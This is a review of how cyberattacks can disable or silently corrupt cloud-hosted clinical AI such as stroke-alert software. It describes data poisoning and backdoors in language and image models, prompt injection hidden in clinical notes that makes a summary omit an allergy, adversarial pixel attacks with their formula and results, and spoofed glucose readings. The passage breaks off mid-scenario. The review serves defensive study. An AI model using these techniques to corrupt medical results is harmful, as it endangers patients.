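# Cloud-hosted clinical AI under cyberattack: silent failure, ransomware and design requirements

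## How cloud-hosted clinical AI works, and what a silent failure is

Cloud-hosted clinical AI is software for patient care whose model runs on remote computers managed by a vendor or cloud provider. Hospitals send it scans, heart tracings, laboratory values or clinical notes, and it returns a measurement, risk score, draft report or alert. The hospital avoids the cost of buying and maintaining the computers that large models need, but its clinicians act on output from machines that it does not run and can only partly inspect.

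A cyberattack can stop such a system, as in a ransomware attack, where criminals use malicious software to lock systems or data and demand payment to release them. An attack can also change the system's results while leaving it running. Staff usually notice a stoppage quickly, but they may never notice a wrong result, because it arrives in the usual place and looks like any other.

Most of the medical AI that regulators have authorised works on images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates much clinical software as medical devices, keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. On 30 September 2025 the list had 1,357 entries, including 1,039 in radiology and 130 in cardiovascular medicine, according to Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a paper the non-profit MITRE Corporation produced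 for the US government. The FDA updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New*, its log of web page changes. Later that month, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices, including 1,230 in radiology, 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology.

These figures count products and don't show how many patients each one reaches or which products are cloud-hosted. Some makers offer both local and cloud hosting. The stroke software in Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke*, for example, runs on a server "on premise or in the cloud". The list also omits much of the AI in daily clinical use. Mesko found no authorised device that uses a large language model, but Chase and colleagues cite language models that write diagnostic summaries and visit reports as an example of AI that supports clinical work without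 being tied to a medical device.

Authorisation is weak evidence that a product helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every device on the list as of December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Nobody has measured how much most of these products benefit patients, so it is hard to say what patients lose when the software fails.

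### From scanner to phone

Stroke software illustrates the whole chain. Many strokes begin when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the brain. Doctors call a blockage in a large artery a large vessel occlusion, and a specialist can often remove the clot with a catheter. In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that analyses brain scans for these blockages and alerts a specialist. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, describes the route a scan takes.

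The process starts in the hospital, when a patient arrives with signs of a stroke. Staff take a CT angiogram, an X-ray scan that uses injected dye to make the blood in the arteries visible. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive, where radiologists read them. The hospital runs both the scanner and the archive, and it keeps the original images.

A gateway then sends a copy of the scan out of the hospital. Viz.ai supplies the forwarding software and the hospital configures it to work with its scanner, archive or local image router, so they share responsibility at the point where the data leave the hospital's control. The software selects scans by their metadata and transmits them through a secured channel. A similar product from Aidoc, for clots in the lungs, removes the patient's identity before the upload. In that product's FDA clearance, fetching, de-identifying, uploading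 and analysing a scan and sending back a notification took 26 seconds on average.

The analysis runs on a server the device maker manages. ContaCT first discards scans that are incomplete or technically poor, and checks that the dye is visible and that no metal, such as an aneurysm clip, obscures the brain. It then removes the skull from the image, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. Dye cannot flow freely past a clot, so a short dye-filled segment suggests a blockage. If the segment is shorter than a fixed threshold (60 mm in the version the FDA reviewed), the server sends an alert.

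The alert appears in the maker's app on the specialist's phone, with a link to a compressed preview of the scan. The specialist is supposed to open the full images on a diagnostic workstation before making any treatment decision. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the same scan as usual, whether or not the software has flagged it.

Viz.ai later renamed the product Viz LVO. Its 2022 clearance, also available from Innolitics, covers the end of the internal carotid artery and the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery. A clot elsewhere in the brain may therefore produce no alert even when every component works as designed.

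### Who runs the computers, and whether the model changes

Cloud services divide the work between provider and customer in different ways. Chase and colleagues use the three service models defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and has little or no control over the systems it runs on. In platform as a service, the customer runs its own application, while the provider controls the operating system, storage and machines. In infrastructure as a service, the customer rents servers and networks and installs its own operating systems and applications.

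A stroke alert can involve two of these relationships at once. The hospital buys software as a service from the device maker, which may own its servers or be a customer of a large cloud provider under any of the three models. If the maker uses a cloud provider, the hospital's contract is still with the maker, and the hospital may have no direct dealings with the company whose computers process its patients' scans.

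Chase and colleagues see both drawbacks and benefits in cloud hosting. Hospitals and makers give up some control over data and equipment. Medical device regulators do not oversee cloud providers, and a maker can test the security of a provider's systems only on the provider's terms. One attack on a shared service can affect many hospitals, and when a result looks suspicious, the records that would explain it may be spread over three organisations. The benefits are that a cloud provider secures the lower layers of the system, supplies tools for monitoring and for finding vulnerabilities, and normally keeps spare capacity in case a server fails. A small hospital might struggle to match that with its own server.

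The model can be locked or adaptive. A locked model finishes learning before release and stays the same until the maker issues a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use. Viz LVO is locked, according to the clearance that Innolitics reproduces.

Locking a model helps security because its maker can rerun the same version on the same test scans, and a different score means something in the system has changed. An adaptive model is supposed to change, so a different score is harder to interpret. Chase and colleagues add that continuous learning may bypass the checks that would reveal an attack, and that it gives an attacker more chances to feed the model false data. However, locking slows improvement and requires more manual work with each update. It also protects only the model, so an attacker can still alter the scan on its way in or the message on its way out.

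### Why minutes matter

Doctors call stroke treatment time-sensitive because its benefit shrinks within minutes or hours. The same is true of treatment for heart attack, cardiac arrest, sepsis and major trauma. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, the tissue beyond it loses its blood supply and progressively dies, so removing the clot later saves less of the brain. In the 2018 decision summary available at Innolitics, the FDA cited an estimate by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute saved between the onset of symptoms and clot removal gives the patient, on average, 4.2 more days of healthy life. At that rate, a ten-minute delay means losing about six weeks of healthy life.

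Patients vary widely around this average, and in some the tissue survives for hours. The same summary gives a median of 202 minutes from first symptoms to a reopened artery for patients who went straight to a hospital able to perform the procedure, and about 312 minutes for those who first went somewhere else. The software affects one part of this time, the interval between the scan and the specialist hearing about it. In the maker's own test on 44 cases, it shortened that interval by 51 minutes on average.

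### Loud and silent failure

In security, integrity means that a system's data, code and results are unaltered, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. Chase and colleagues write that an attacker who encrypts a cloud-based medical device's data can make the device unavailable, while one who changes its data or code can make it work incorrectly, which could lead to misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment.

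Suppose the stroke-alert service goes down. The app shows an error or the vendor phones the hospital, and the stroke team goes back to relying on calls from the radiologist. This is a loud failure, meaning that the system has stopped or visibly malfunctioned and its users know they cannot rely on it. Patients may be treated later, but nobody is misled about what the scan shows.

Now suppose the service is up. The gateway forwards a scan, the server processes it in the usual few minutes, and the result is "no blockage" for a patient whose artery is blocked. This is a silent failure, in which the system keeps returning results in the normal form and time, but they are wrong and nothing signals an error. An attacker could have altered the scan, the model or the message, or the cause could be an ordinary fault. The stroke team would see the same thing in each case.

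The two pairs of terms overlap but don't match exactly. An attack on integrity can be loud, as it would be if the service suddenly flagged every patient. Stroke-alert software shows how a loss of availability can be quiet, because it never sends a message that reads "no blockage". According to the decision summary at Innolitics, the phone alerts the specialist if the software suspects a blockage and does nothing if it finds none, whether or not the software is right. The phone also does nothing if a server has crashed or a gateway has stopped forwarding scans, so unless someone monitors the connection, an outage looks the same as a run of patients without blockages.

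A specialist who receives a false alarm usually opens the scan, sees normal arteries and dismisses the alert within minutes. When an alert is missing, nobody has a reason to open the scan.

Even when it works properly, the software sends no alert for most scans. Another cloud-hosted product for the same kind of blockage, described in a filing at Innolitics, flagged 81.4% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly left 85.5% of the other scans unflagged. The predictive values in the filing correspond to a population in which one scan in ten shows a blockage. Out of 1,000 such scans, the product would flag about 81 of the 100 blockages and raise about 131 false alarms. It would send no alert for the remaining 788, of which 19 would be missed blockages. A hospital that scanned five such patients a day would get no alerts on about three days in ten, even with the product working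 normally. Any three days in a row would pass without an alert about 3% of the time. A total loss of alerts could therefore look like normal variation for a few days, and an attack that suppressed only some of them would be even harder to notice.

A single missed blockage is weak evidence of tampering. A radiologist may find the clot an hour later, and someone may ask why no alert came. But ContaCT flagged only 87.8% of the blockages in the test that the FDA reviewed, so it normally misses about one in eight. To tell tampering from ordinary error, a hospital would have to compare many scans with the record of alerts.

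The FDA considered missed cases in 2018 and judged them acceptable. It reasoned that radiologists read every scan anyway, so a patient whom the software misses is no worse off than a patient in a hospital without it. That holds only if clinicians act the same way when no alert arrives as they would without the software. In April 2022 the agency wrote to health care providers about information from real-world use, which suggested that they might not know what the software was for (*Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, 2022). It reminded them that the software cannot rule out a blockage and that an unflagged scan may still contain one. The letter gave no number of affected patients, so the size of the problem is unknown. If a team has come to treat the absence of an alert as a negative result, a patient affected by a silent failure loses the head start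 that the alert would have given, and may also lose some of the urgency with which the team would otherwise have looked at the scan.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of research on these failures support different conclusions. Threat analyses identify where an attacker could interfere, but they can't establish how often anyone does. Laboratory attacks show that a given model can be fooled under given conditions, which may differ greatly from those in a hospital. Experiments with clinicians measure how often people catch a wrong result, and tests of detection methods measure how often software does. Studies of patients during ransomware attacks come closest to measuring actual harm, but they cover almost entirely obvious failures and seldom involve AI. Incident reports describe real events but leave out any failure that nobody noticed. Simulations can estimate what a hospital would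 lose by switching a system off, though the estimates depend on the assumptions used. Regulatory documents establish what device makers have to do, but not whether it works.

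## Threat analyses: where an attacker could change the result

In a threat analysis, the analyst reasons from a description of a system, without attacking a real hospital. The description might cover the route of a scan from the hospital to a vendor's server and back. At each step, the analyst asks what an attacker could alter, what access that would take and how the change could reach a patient. The result is a list of attack paths that the design leaves open, which helps whoever has to close them. Some analyses attach numbers to the paths, and those numbers depend on assumptions. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (2026) models attacks on an invented hospital network and warns that its results are not validated estimates of attack probability or patient harm.

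### The points of attack

An attacker who wants a clinician to see a wrong result can interfere at seven points: the training data, the model file and its software libraries, the connected device, the input in transit, the cloud server, the returned result and the user account.

Data poisoning means adding false examples to a model's training data to change what it learns. Chase and colleagues note that if an attacker tampers with the cloud service where a manufacturer trains its model, every device released with that model carries the fault. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 false images to a collection of a million, causing the model to miss early lung cancers more often in some groups of patients. Radiologists would see an ordinary unflagged scan each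 time. Even if someone noticed the pattern, it would resemble known health disparities.

Developers often start from a model that someone else trained and run it with software libraries that others wrote. An attacker can tamper with either before the developer downloads it. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* that an attacker could plant a backdoor by doctoring a model file in a public repository, without accessing a hospital's network. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so clinicians would see the product work well until a scan contained the trigger. Hospitals that build their own models face the same risk because they use the same starting models and libraries.

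The connected device, often made by another company, is the scanner, camera, heart monitor or glucose meter that supplies the model's input. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that IDx-DR, a product that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, uses a camera that comes with a Windows 7 computer. Windows 7 has known security flaws. A compromised device can send a false measurement in the right format and within a plausible range. The model then calculates correctly from it, and the clinician sees a reasonable answer that isn't based on the patient's real measurements.

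When an attacker alters an input in transit, the effect depends largely on which copy they change. If they alter the copy of a scan that a stroke-alert gateway sends to the vendor, the software may miss the clot, but the radiologist who reads the original can still find it. If they alter the archive before the gateway makes its copy, the radiologist and the software both see the altered scan, so their agreement is no evidence that the result is correct. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which intruders place 47 fabricated images in a hospital's archive. A radiologist reports a nonexistent 12 mm lung nodule in one of them, and the patient undergoes a biopsy.

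An attacker can also change what a language model does with a clinical note or referral letter by hiding instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. The clinician might then read a fluent summary that leaves out an allergy.

On the cloud server, an attacker can change the model, the stored data or the code around the model. Changing a single setting might be enough. For example, if an attacker lowered the length threshold in ContaCT, the Viz.ai stroke software, the specialist would receive fewer alerts even though the software still measured arteries correctly. Servers are also a common way in. According to the law firm Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), about 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 study began with a software vulnerability, and it was the first time in the study's 19 years that more breaches began this way than with a stolen password.

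An attacker can also alter a correct result after the server produces it, by changing a number in a report or holding back an alert. If the software finds a clot and the alert is held back, the specialist isn't notified, even though the vendor's records show the finding. Comparing those records with what the hospital received would expose the problem, but the hospital has only what it received.

Finally, an attacker can use someone else's account. A clinician's login might let the attacker change a report, and an engineer's might give access to the model itself. Rahi and colleagues collected public records on 44 criminal and state-backed groups, malware families and campaigns that have targeted healthcare, and found that 12 used valid accounts. Activity through a valid account leaves log entries that look like ordinary work. A stolen account on a hospital's office systems typically leads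 to a data breach, but Rahi and colleagues argue that on a platform that runs a diagnostic model, the only sign of the theft could be slightly worse decisions at the bedside.

An attack at three of the seven points (the connected device, the input in transit and the returned result) leaves the model exactly as its maker released it. A vendor could confirm that the model file is unaltered, rerun its test scans and get the usual score while patients were getting wrong results, because the test scans never pass through the compromised camera or gateway. Mitra and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient to secure only the AI device, since an attacker can enter through other equipment on the network and feed the device false data without breaking into it. Checking the file doesn't help against poisoned training data either, because the fault was in the file from the start.

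### One service, many hospitals

For MITRE's April 2026 paper, Chase and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed device makers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. This method is good for finding out what people in the field worry about and where responsibility is unclear. The researchers didn't try to measure how common attacks are, which this method can't establish.

Its distinction between a cloud device that is unavailable and one that operates incorrectly corresponds fairly closely to the distinction between loud and silent failure. Chase and colleagues cite the ransomware attack on the cancer-treatment company Elekta, which affected more than 170 facilities, as an example of how far one attack can spread.

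That attack was obvious, but a silent attack on a shared server could reach as many hospitals while showing each one only its own small share of the errors. If the AI missed one extra clot a month at each of 170 hospitals, few of them would suspect a problem. The vendor would see all 170 extra misses only if the hospitals reported them, and a hospital that regards a missing alert as normal has little reason to report it.

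Even a reported error may be hard to explain. In conventional software, engineers can usually reproduce an error by rerunning the same input, then trace it through the code. Chase and colleagues note that many AI systems give varying outputs for the same input and provide little information about how they reached them. This applies most to language models, which also produce fabricated statements without being attacked. A false statement in a draft report could therefore be an ordinary fabrication or the effect of an attack, and Chase and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes make fabrications more frequent.

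### Eight scenarios and their delays

Abtahi and colleagues provide the most detailed threat analysis of data poisoning in medicine. They drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, most of them laboratory work on how to corrupt a model, and wrote eight hypothetical scenarios that apply the findings to health care. The typical attacker in these scenarios is an insider with ordinary access, such as a radiology technician or data analyst, who can add records but can't change the model's code.

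| What the attacker corrupts | Possible effect | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive images used to retrain a pneumonia model | Missed pneumonia in some patient groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Feedback used to tune a clinical language model | Biased drug recommendations | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Feedback to software that schedules operating rooms | Favoured surgeons or facilities | 3–6 months | Medium |
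| One hospital's contribution to a jointly trained pathology model | Misclassified rare cancers | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Medical records, through staged patient visits | Errors in every model trained on the records | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Past decisions on organ transplants | Bias towards some centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Past decisions on intensive care during a crisis | Lower priority for some groups | More than 1 year | Low |
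| A general medical model, at its vendor | The same flaw in 50–200 institutions | More than 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are hypothetical and that the delays are based on expert judgement. None of the eight scenarios is rated "high" confidence, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

The article's main estimate is that poisoning commonly takes 6 to 12 months to detect and can take years. The experiments it tabulates measured how often poisoning succeeds, not how long a hospital takes to notice it. The estimates also vary within the article. For the crisis scenario, the summary table gives a delay of more than a year, while the text gives 6 to 12 months. The conclusion gives 12 to 24 months or more for poisoning in general. Because there is no documented case to time, the figures are best read as a reasoned guess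 that detection would be slow.

The time needed to detect a bias probably depends on how soon each patient's true diagnosis or outcome is known. A transplant programme may need years of survival data to recognise one. In stroke care, a radiologist often finds the missed clot the same day, so evidence accumulates much faster, though someone still has to collect it. The pneumonia scenario also assumes a model that keeps retraining on the hospital's own archive. A locked product such as Viz LVO would be exposed to this attack only if its maker gathered images from that hospital for the next version.

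### Whether privacy law protects the attacker

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law hinders detection, and their main example is an attack that uses staged clinic visits. The attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. The software that writes up each consultation records what they say, and models later trained on those records learn a false pattern. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000. The attacker doesn't have to break into any system, and each visit looks legitimate on its own.

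An analyst would have to compare many patients' records to discover the scheme. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, both restrict such comparisons. Abtahi and colleagues see a paradox here, because a hospital needs a legal basis to search for coordinated visits, but the evidence to establish that basis comes from the search.

They acknowledge that both laws permit the use of patient data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and so describe the obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital has to set up a formal monitoring programme, document why it needs one and avoid discriminating against the patients it flags. Many hospitals prefer not to screen identifiable records on a large scale because they fear breaking the rules. In practice, the law seems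 to slow detection mainly by adding work and making hospitals cautious.

Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) notes that the logs of a clinical AI system contain new copies of patient data, which need protection too. If a hospital keeps a full record of what the model received and returned, it can investigate a wrong result more easily, but a breach could expose more patient data.

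For most of the seven attack points, though, privacy law is a minor obstacle. Checking a model file, rerunning a set of test scans or counting the week's alerts doesn't require comparing named patients. In the scenario of a corrupted vendor model, Abtahi and colleagues instead blame both hospitals' trust in their vendors and the contracts that prevent hospitals from examining proprietary models closely.

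### Working back from the harm

A map of attack points traces where a weakness could lead, while systems-theoretic security analysis works backwards from the harm. The method grew out of a theory of accidents in which the basic problem is inadequate control. In such an accident, a pump, a program or a doctor takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because of false information, even though every component is working as designed.

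Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, set out the method in five steps. The analyst names the unacceptable losses, identifies the hazards that could cause them, lists the system actions that affect the patient, works out when each would be unsafe, and writes constraints to prevent those conditions.

Mitra and colleagues apply the approach to d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. The loss is injury or death, and the hazard is dangerously low blood sugar. The action that could cause it is a dose of insulin larger than the patient needs, which the app could recommend if it received false glucose readings. The analyst therefore traces the readings back from the model, which can run on a cloud server, to the patient's glucose meter. In this example, the readings travel over the patient's home Wi-Fi, and the router has a known, unpatched flaw that an inspection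 of the model alone would miss. A natural constraint would be that the app must reject any reading whose origin it can't verify.

The example shows a possible attack path but not how easy it would be to follow. Mitra and colleagues assume the router is unpatched, and their tool generates attack steps whether or not the system has safeguards that would stop them.

They also report a manual review of 15 AI devices, 11 of which they judged susceptible to false input data. They based this on device descriptions, published research and lists of known flaws, without attacking the devices, and for several products they had to guess which kind of model was inside. They separately checked the summaries that makers submit to the FDA. For more than 65% of AI devices, the maker either gave no information on how it had assessed security or used a method they considered inadequate. Public summaries leave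 out a good deal, so some of those makers may have done thorough assessments without describing them, which limits what the figure shows about how secure the devices are.

This analysis is slow to do by hand, and SAMD is an attempt to automate it with language models. Hallajiyan and colleagues tried it on five FDA-cleared products: d-Nav, IDx-DR, and one program each for measuring bone density from CT scans, assessing embryos, and measuring pulse and breathing rates from video. The tool uses a product's documents to identify its technologies, searches a public catalogue for known flaws in them, and prompts a language model to pick out flaws that could let someone insert false data. It then drafts an outline of how an attack might proceed and affect the patient.

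SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents. It retrieved 165 flaws and flagged 57 as relevant. Human reviewers confirmed 36 of those 57 (63.2%), so about one warning in three was false. A security team could tolerate that if the tool missed little. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked 22 of the 108 flaws it had rejected and found no mistakes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if five of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would have missed all of them about three times in ten. The tool also looked only at the ten most recent flaws for each technology, which makes it a poor fit for hospitals with old equipment.

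The paper's most prominent figure, 95.3% accuracy for the attack outlines, is the average of five device scores: four of 100% and one of 76.5% for IDx-DR. IDx-DR accounted for 17 of the 36 outlines and the embryo program for only one, so counting every outline equally gives about 89%. Two other language models judged whether each outline was consistent with the device and the flaw, so the score doesn't show that any of the attacks would work.

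Even so, SAMD saves substantial time. It took about three minutes for IDx-DR, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review, but the tool already looks useful for producing a list of leads for an expert.

### Who would want to do this

Abtahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might corrupt a medical model to harm a particular group of patients, sabotage a hospital, damage a competitor, serve an ideology or gain personally. They also imagine a state planting a flaw in a widely used model to exploit in a later conflict. These motives are hypothetical, as are the scenarios they accompany.

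Fraud has had the most attention. A 2019 policy article in *Science* discussed adversarial inputs in American health insurance. These are images or data that someone deliberately alters so that a model gets them wrong. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, noted in its summary that such inputs had yet to make a significant impact outside research. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) repeats the concern, citing a fraudulent claim that passes because a model scores its risk too low as an example.

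A sceptic can answer that criminals can make money more easily with ransomware. A hospital that has lost its systems has a strong reason to pay for their return, but one that doesn't know its results are wrong has no reason to pay. Subtle tampering also takes more knowledge of medicine and of the model. Known breaches fit this view. Verizon's 2026 study counted 1,438 healthcare breaches in a year, with a financial motive in 99% and espionage in 2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

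Those figures cover only breaches that somebody discovered. Victims notice ransomware, but successful silent tampering would be missing from the count whether it was rare or common. This weakens the sceptic's evidence, but it is not evidence that such tampering happens. Rahi and colleagues show that intruders can stay hidden, since five documented campaigns lasted 517 days on average, but a long intrusion does not show that anyone altered a diagnosis.

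Some people profit from the wrong result itself and need no ransom. The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), by one of the researchers behind the *Science* article, proposes asking whether the person who sends data to the model has different interests from the person who runs it. It concedes that in many settings the answer may be no. A stroke-alert service is probably one of them, because the hospital that sends the scan wants the clot found. An insurer's model that approves payment for procedures differs because a dishonest clinic gains from every approval.

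Ransomware is therefore the more likely attack on stroke alerts and similar services, and silent tampering would usually require someone who wants to hurt patients or the hospital. An attacker could also combine extortion and tampering by proving that one patient's result had been altered, then demanding money to reveal which others were wrong. The hospital would have to decide whether it could trust any of its results.

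## Laboratory attacks on models that read images and measurements

Threat analyses assume that an attacker who can alter a scan, a reading or a running model can also make the result wrong. Laboratory experiments test that assumption. A researcher acts as the attacker, usually with public data and a model trained for the experiment, and measures the model's accuracy before and after the attack.

### Why a small change can be enough

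An image classifier turns the brightness values of an image into a score for each possible diagnosis, then returns the diagnosis with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of images for which two diagnoses tie for the highest score. If an image is close to the boundary, a small change to its brightness values is enough to move it across. The model then returns a different diagnosis, although the image looks the same to a person.

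The standard attack looks for the change that makes the model as wrong as possible while no pixel changes by more than a small limit, epsilon:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct diagnosis and δ the change to the pixels. The weights θ are the numbers the model learned in training, and the loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from the correct diagnosis. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an epsilon of 0.02 means each pixel can lighten or darken by at most 2% of the full range.

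Developers train a model by calculating how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker does the same calculation for the pixels and adjusts their values to increase the loss. The fast gradient method does this in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time and bringing any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed limit. It usually causes more errors than the one-step method.

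Random noise of the same size changes a model's score far less than a deliberate attack does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In a simple case, each value has the same influence on the score. If an attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, all 150,528 small effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 388 times a single effect, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. The attack therefore moves the score roughly 388 times as far as the noise. In a real model some pixels matter more than others, which narrows the gap, but it remains large.

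### The early medical experiments

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tried this on three diagnoses in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained separate models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in magnified skin photographs. The attack used 20 steps and an epsilon of 0.02. Some of these researchers later wrote the *Science* article on insurance fraud.

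In the white-box attack, the attacker had the model itself. In the black-box attack, the researchers calculated the changes on a second model of the same design that they had trained separately, then gave the altered images to the target model. They also tested a visible patch with a computed pattern that works on any image, and compared it with a patch made from an ordinary image of the wrong diagnosis.

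| Images given to the model | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An attacker with access to the models made them misclassify every slightly altered image. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, higher than on unaltered images, so a displayed confidence score would have given no warning. When the attacker had no access (a black-box attack), the results varied more, and the skin model still classified more than a third of the images correctly. The black-box attacker did, however, know the target's design. Finlayson and colleagues consider this realistic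 because most medical imaging models start from one of a few public networks.

The patch is easy to see in the image, but an attacker could use it without breaking into a hospital's computers. A dishonest clinic, for example, could stick one on a camera lens. The researchers themselves judged the small changes to be invisible and didn't test whether clinicians could see them.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) trained two image generators to alter CT scans, one by adding lung nodules and the other by removing them. Each generator fills in only a cube of 32 by 32 by 32 points. The adding generator learned from cancerous nodules at least 10 mm across. The removing generator learned from benign nodules under 3 mm, so it replaces a tumour with tissue that would not cause concern. In a blind test, the altered scans usually deceived both radiologists and a screening model.

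The CT-GAN attack is harder to defend against than an adversarial input. A radiologist still sees the collapsed lung in an adversarial X-ray, but a scan altered by CT-GAN shows a nodule that isn't in the patient. Making models less sensitive to small pixel changes would not help, because a model that reports the nodule is describing the image correctly.

Later research confirmed the early results and then turned to defences. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked models for the same three image types and could again manipulate the diagnoses at will. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, tested defences on a skin-lesion model. Adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data, cut the attacks' success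 rate by 58%. It also reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered images by 12%, so diagnoses would be less accurate even if no attack occurred. Combining it with compression and filtering of the incoming images blocked 72% of altered inputs. The paper reports the combination's effect on accuracy inconsistently, as a 3% drop and as 89% of the original accuracy retained.

### A chest X-ray audit in 2026

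In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (May 2026), Gabriel and Yusuf audited DenseNet121, a network that other researchers had used for a well-known chest X-ray model. They trained it on 600 X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then tested it on 150 more, 50 of each kind. They used the one-step attack at 14 strengths, with epsilon rising in equal steps to 0.3.

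Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at an epsilon of 0.021. It then declined more slowly, to 43.3% at 0.15 and 34.7% at 0.3, about what guessing among three diagnoses would give. At 0.021, accuracy fell most on normal X-rays, from 78% to 42%, and the model labelled 24 of the 50 as pneumonia. It also mistook 13 of the 50 COVID-19 cases for other pneumonia.

The fall could begin anywhere below 0.021, which was the smallest change that Gabriel and Yusuf tried. The model would probably also score below 62% against a determined attacker, since Finlayson and colleagues' 20-step attack cut their models' scores to zero at almost the same epsilon. On the other hand, Gabriel and Yusuf acknowledge that the small training set may have made this model unusually fragile, and they cite comparisons in which some newer network designs held up better.

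Two defences did poorly. Taking a majority vote over five shifted or flipped copies of each X-ray raised accuracy to 72.7%. Smoothing, which blurs the image slightly to try to remove the attack, lowered accuracy from 61.3% with no defence to 34.7% in the same test. Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that blurring destroys the fine texture the model relies on but leaves the attack in place.

The first half of that explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how the model performs on blurred, unattacked X-rays. If it scores about a third on those too, the blur alone explains the result, and the experiment does not show whether smoothing removes an attack. In that case, retraining the model on smoothed images might have given a different answer.

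### Do ordinary scanner artefacts do the same?

Gabriel and Yusuf draw a much broader conclusion from the 0.021 figure. They argue that differences in scanner calibration, image compression and poor network transmission change pixels by similar amounts, so deployed systems may already be at risk without any attacker. If so, this would be a far more urgent problem for hospitals than sabotage.

The argument is based on the size of the changes, but their direction also matters. The audit tested changes calculated to do the most harm and did not test random noise, compression or a second scanner. Finlayson and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as non-random and confined to a comparatively small part of the space of possible images, which an artefact would rarely hit by chance. In their tests, an ordinary patch left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, while a computed patch of the same size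 brought it close to zero. Gerhart and Iyangar even used compression as part of a defence.

Artefacts aren't purely random, though. A scanner that slightly darkens every image shifts all the pixels in the same direction, and a model might respond badly to that. Such a shift could cause drift, a loss of accuracy that no attacker caused. A hospital should test for drift, and the test has to use real artefacts. The audit provides no evidence on how much real artefacts reduce accuracy, and its 27-point fall is a poor guide.

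### False readings from a glucose monitor

Models that work on measurements are open to a simpler attack, in which the attacker falsifies the measurement itself. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues simulated this attack on software that, like d-Nav, recommends insulin doses. A sensor on the patient's body sends glucose readings to a phone by Bluetooth, the phone passes them to a model on a cloud server, and the model predicts the patient's glucose over the next 30 to 60 minutes.

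In the scenario, the attacker exploits a known flaw in the Bluetooth link to change the sensor's readings. The attacker can see the meals and insulin doses recorded on the phone but cannot change them, and has no access to the model's internals. The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose in a patient whose level is normal or low, so that the software recommends too much insulin.

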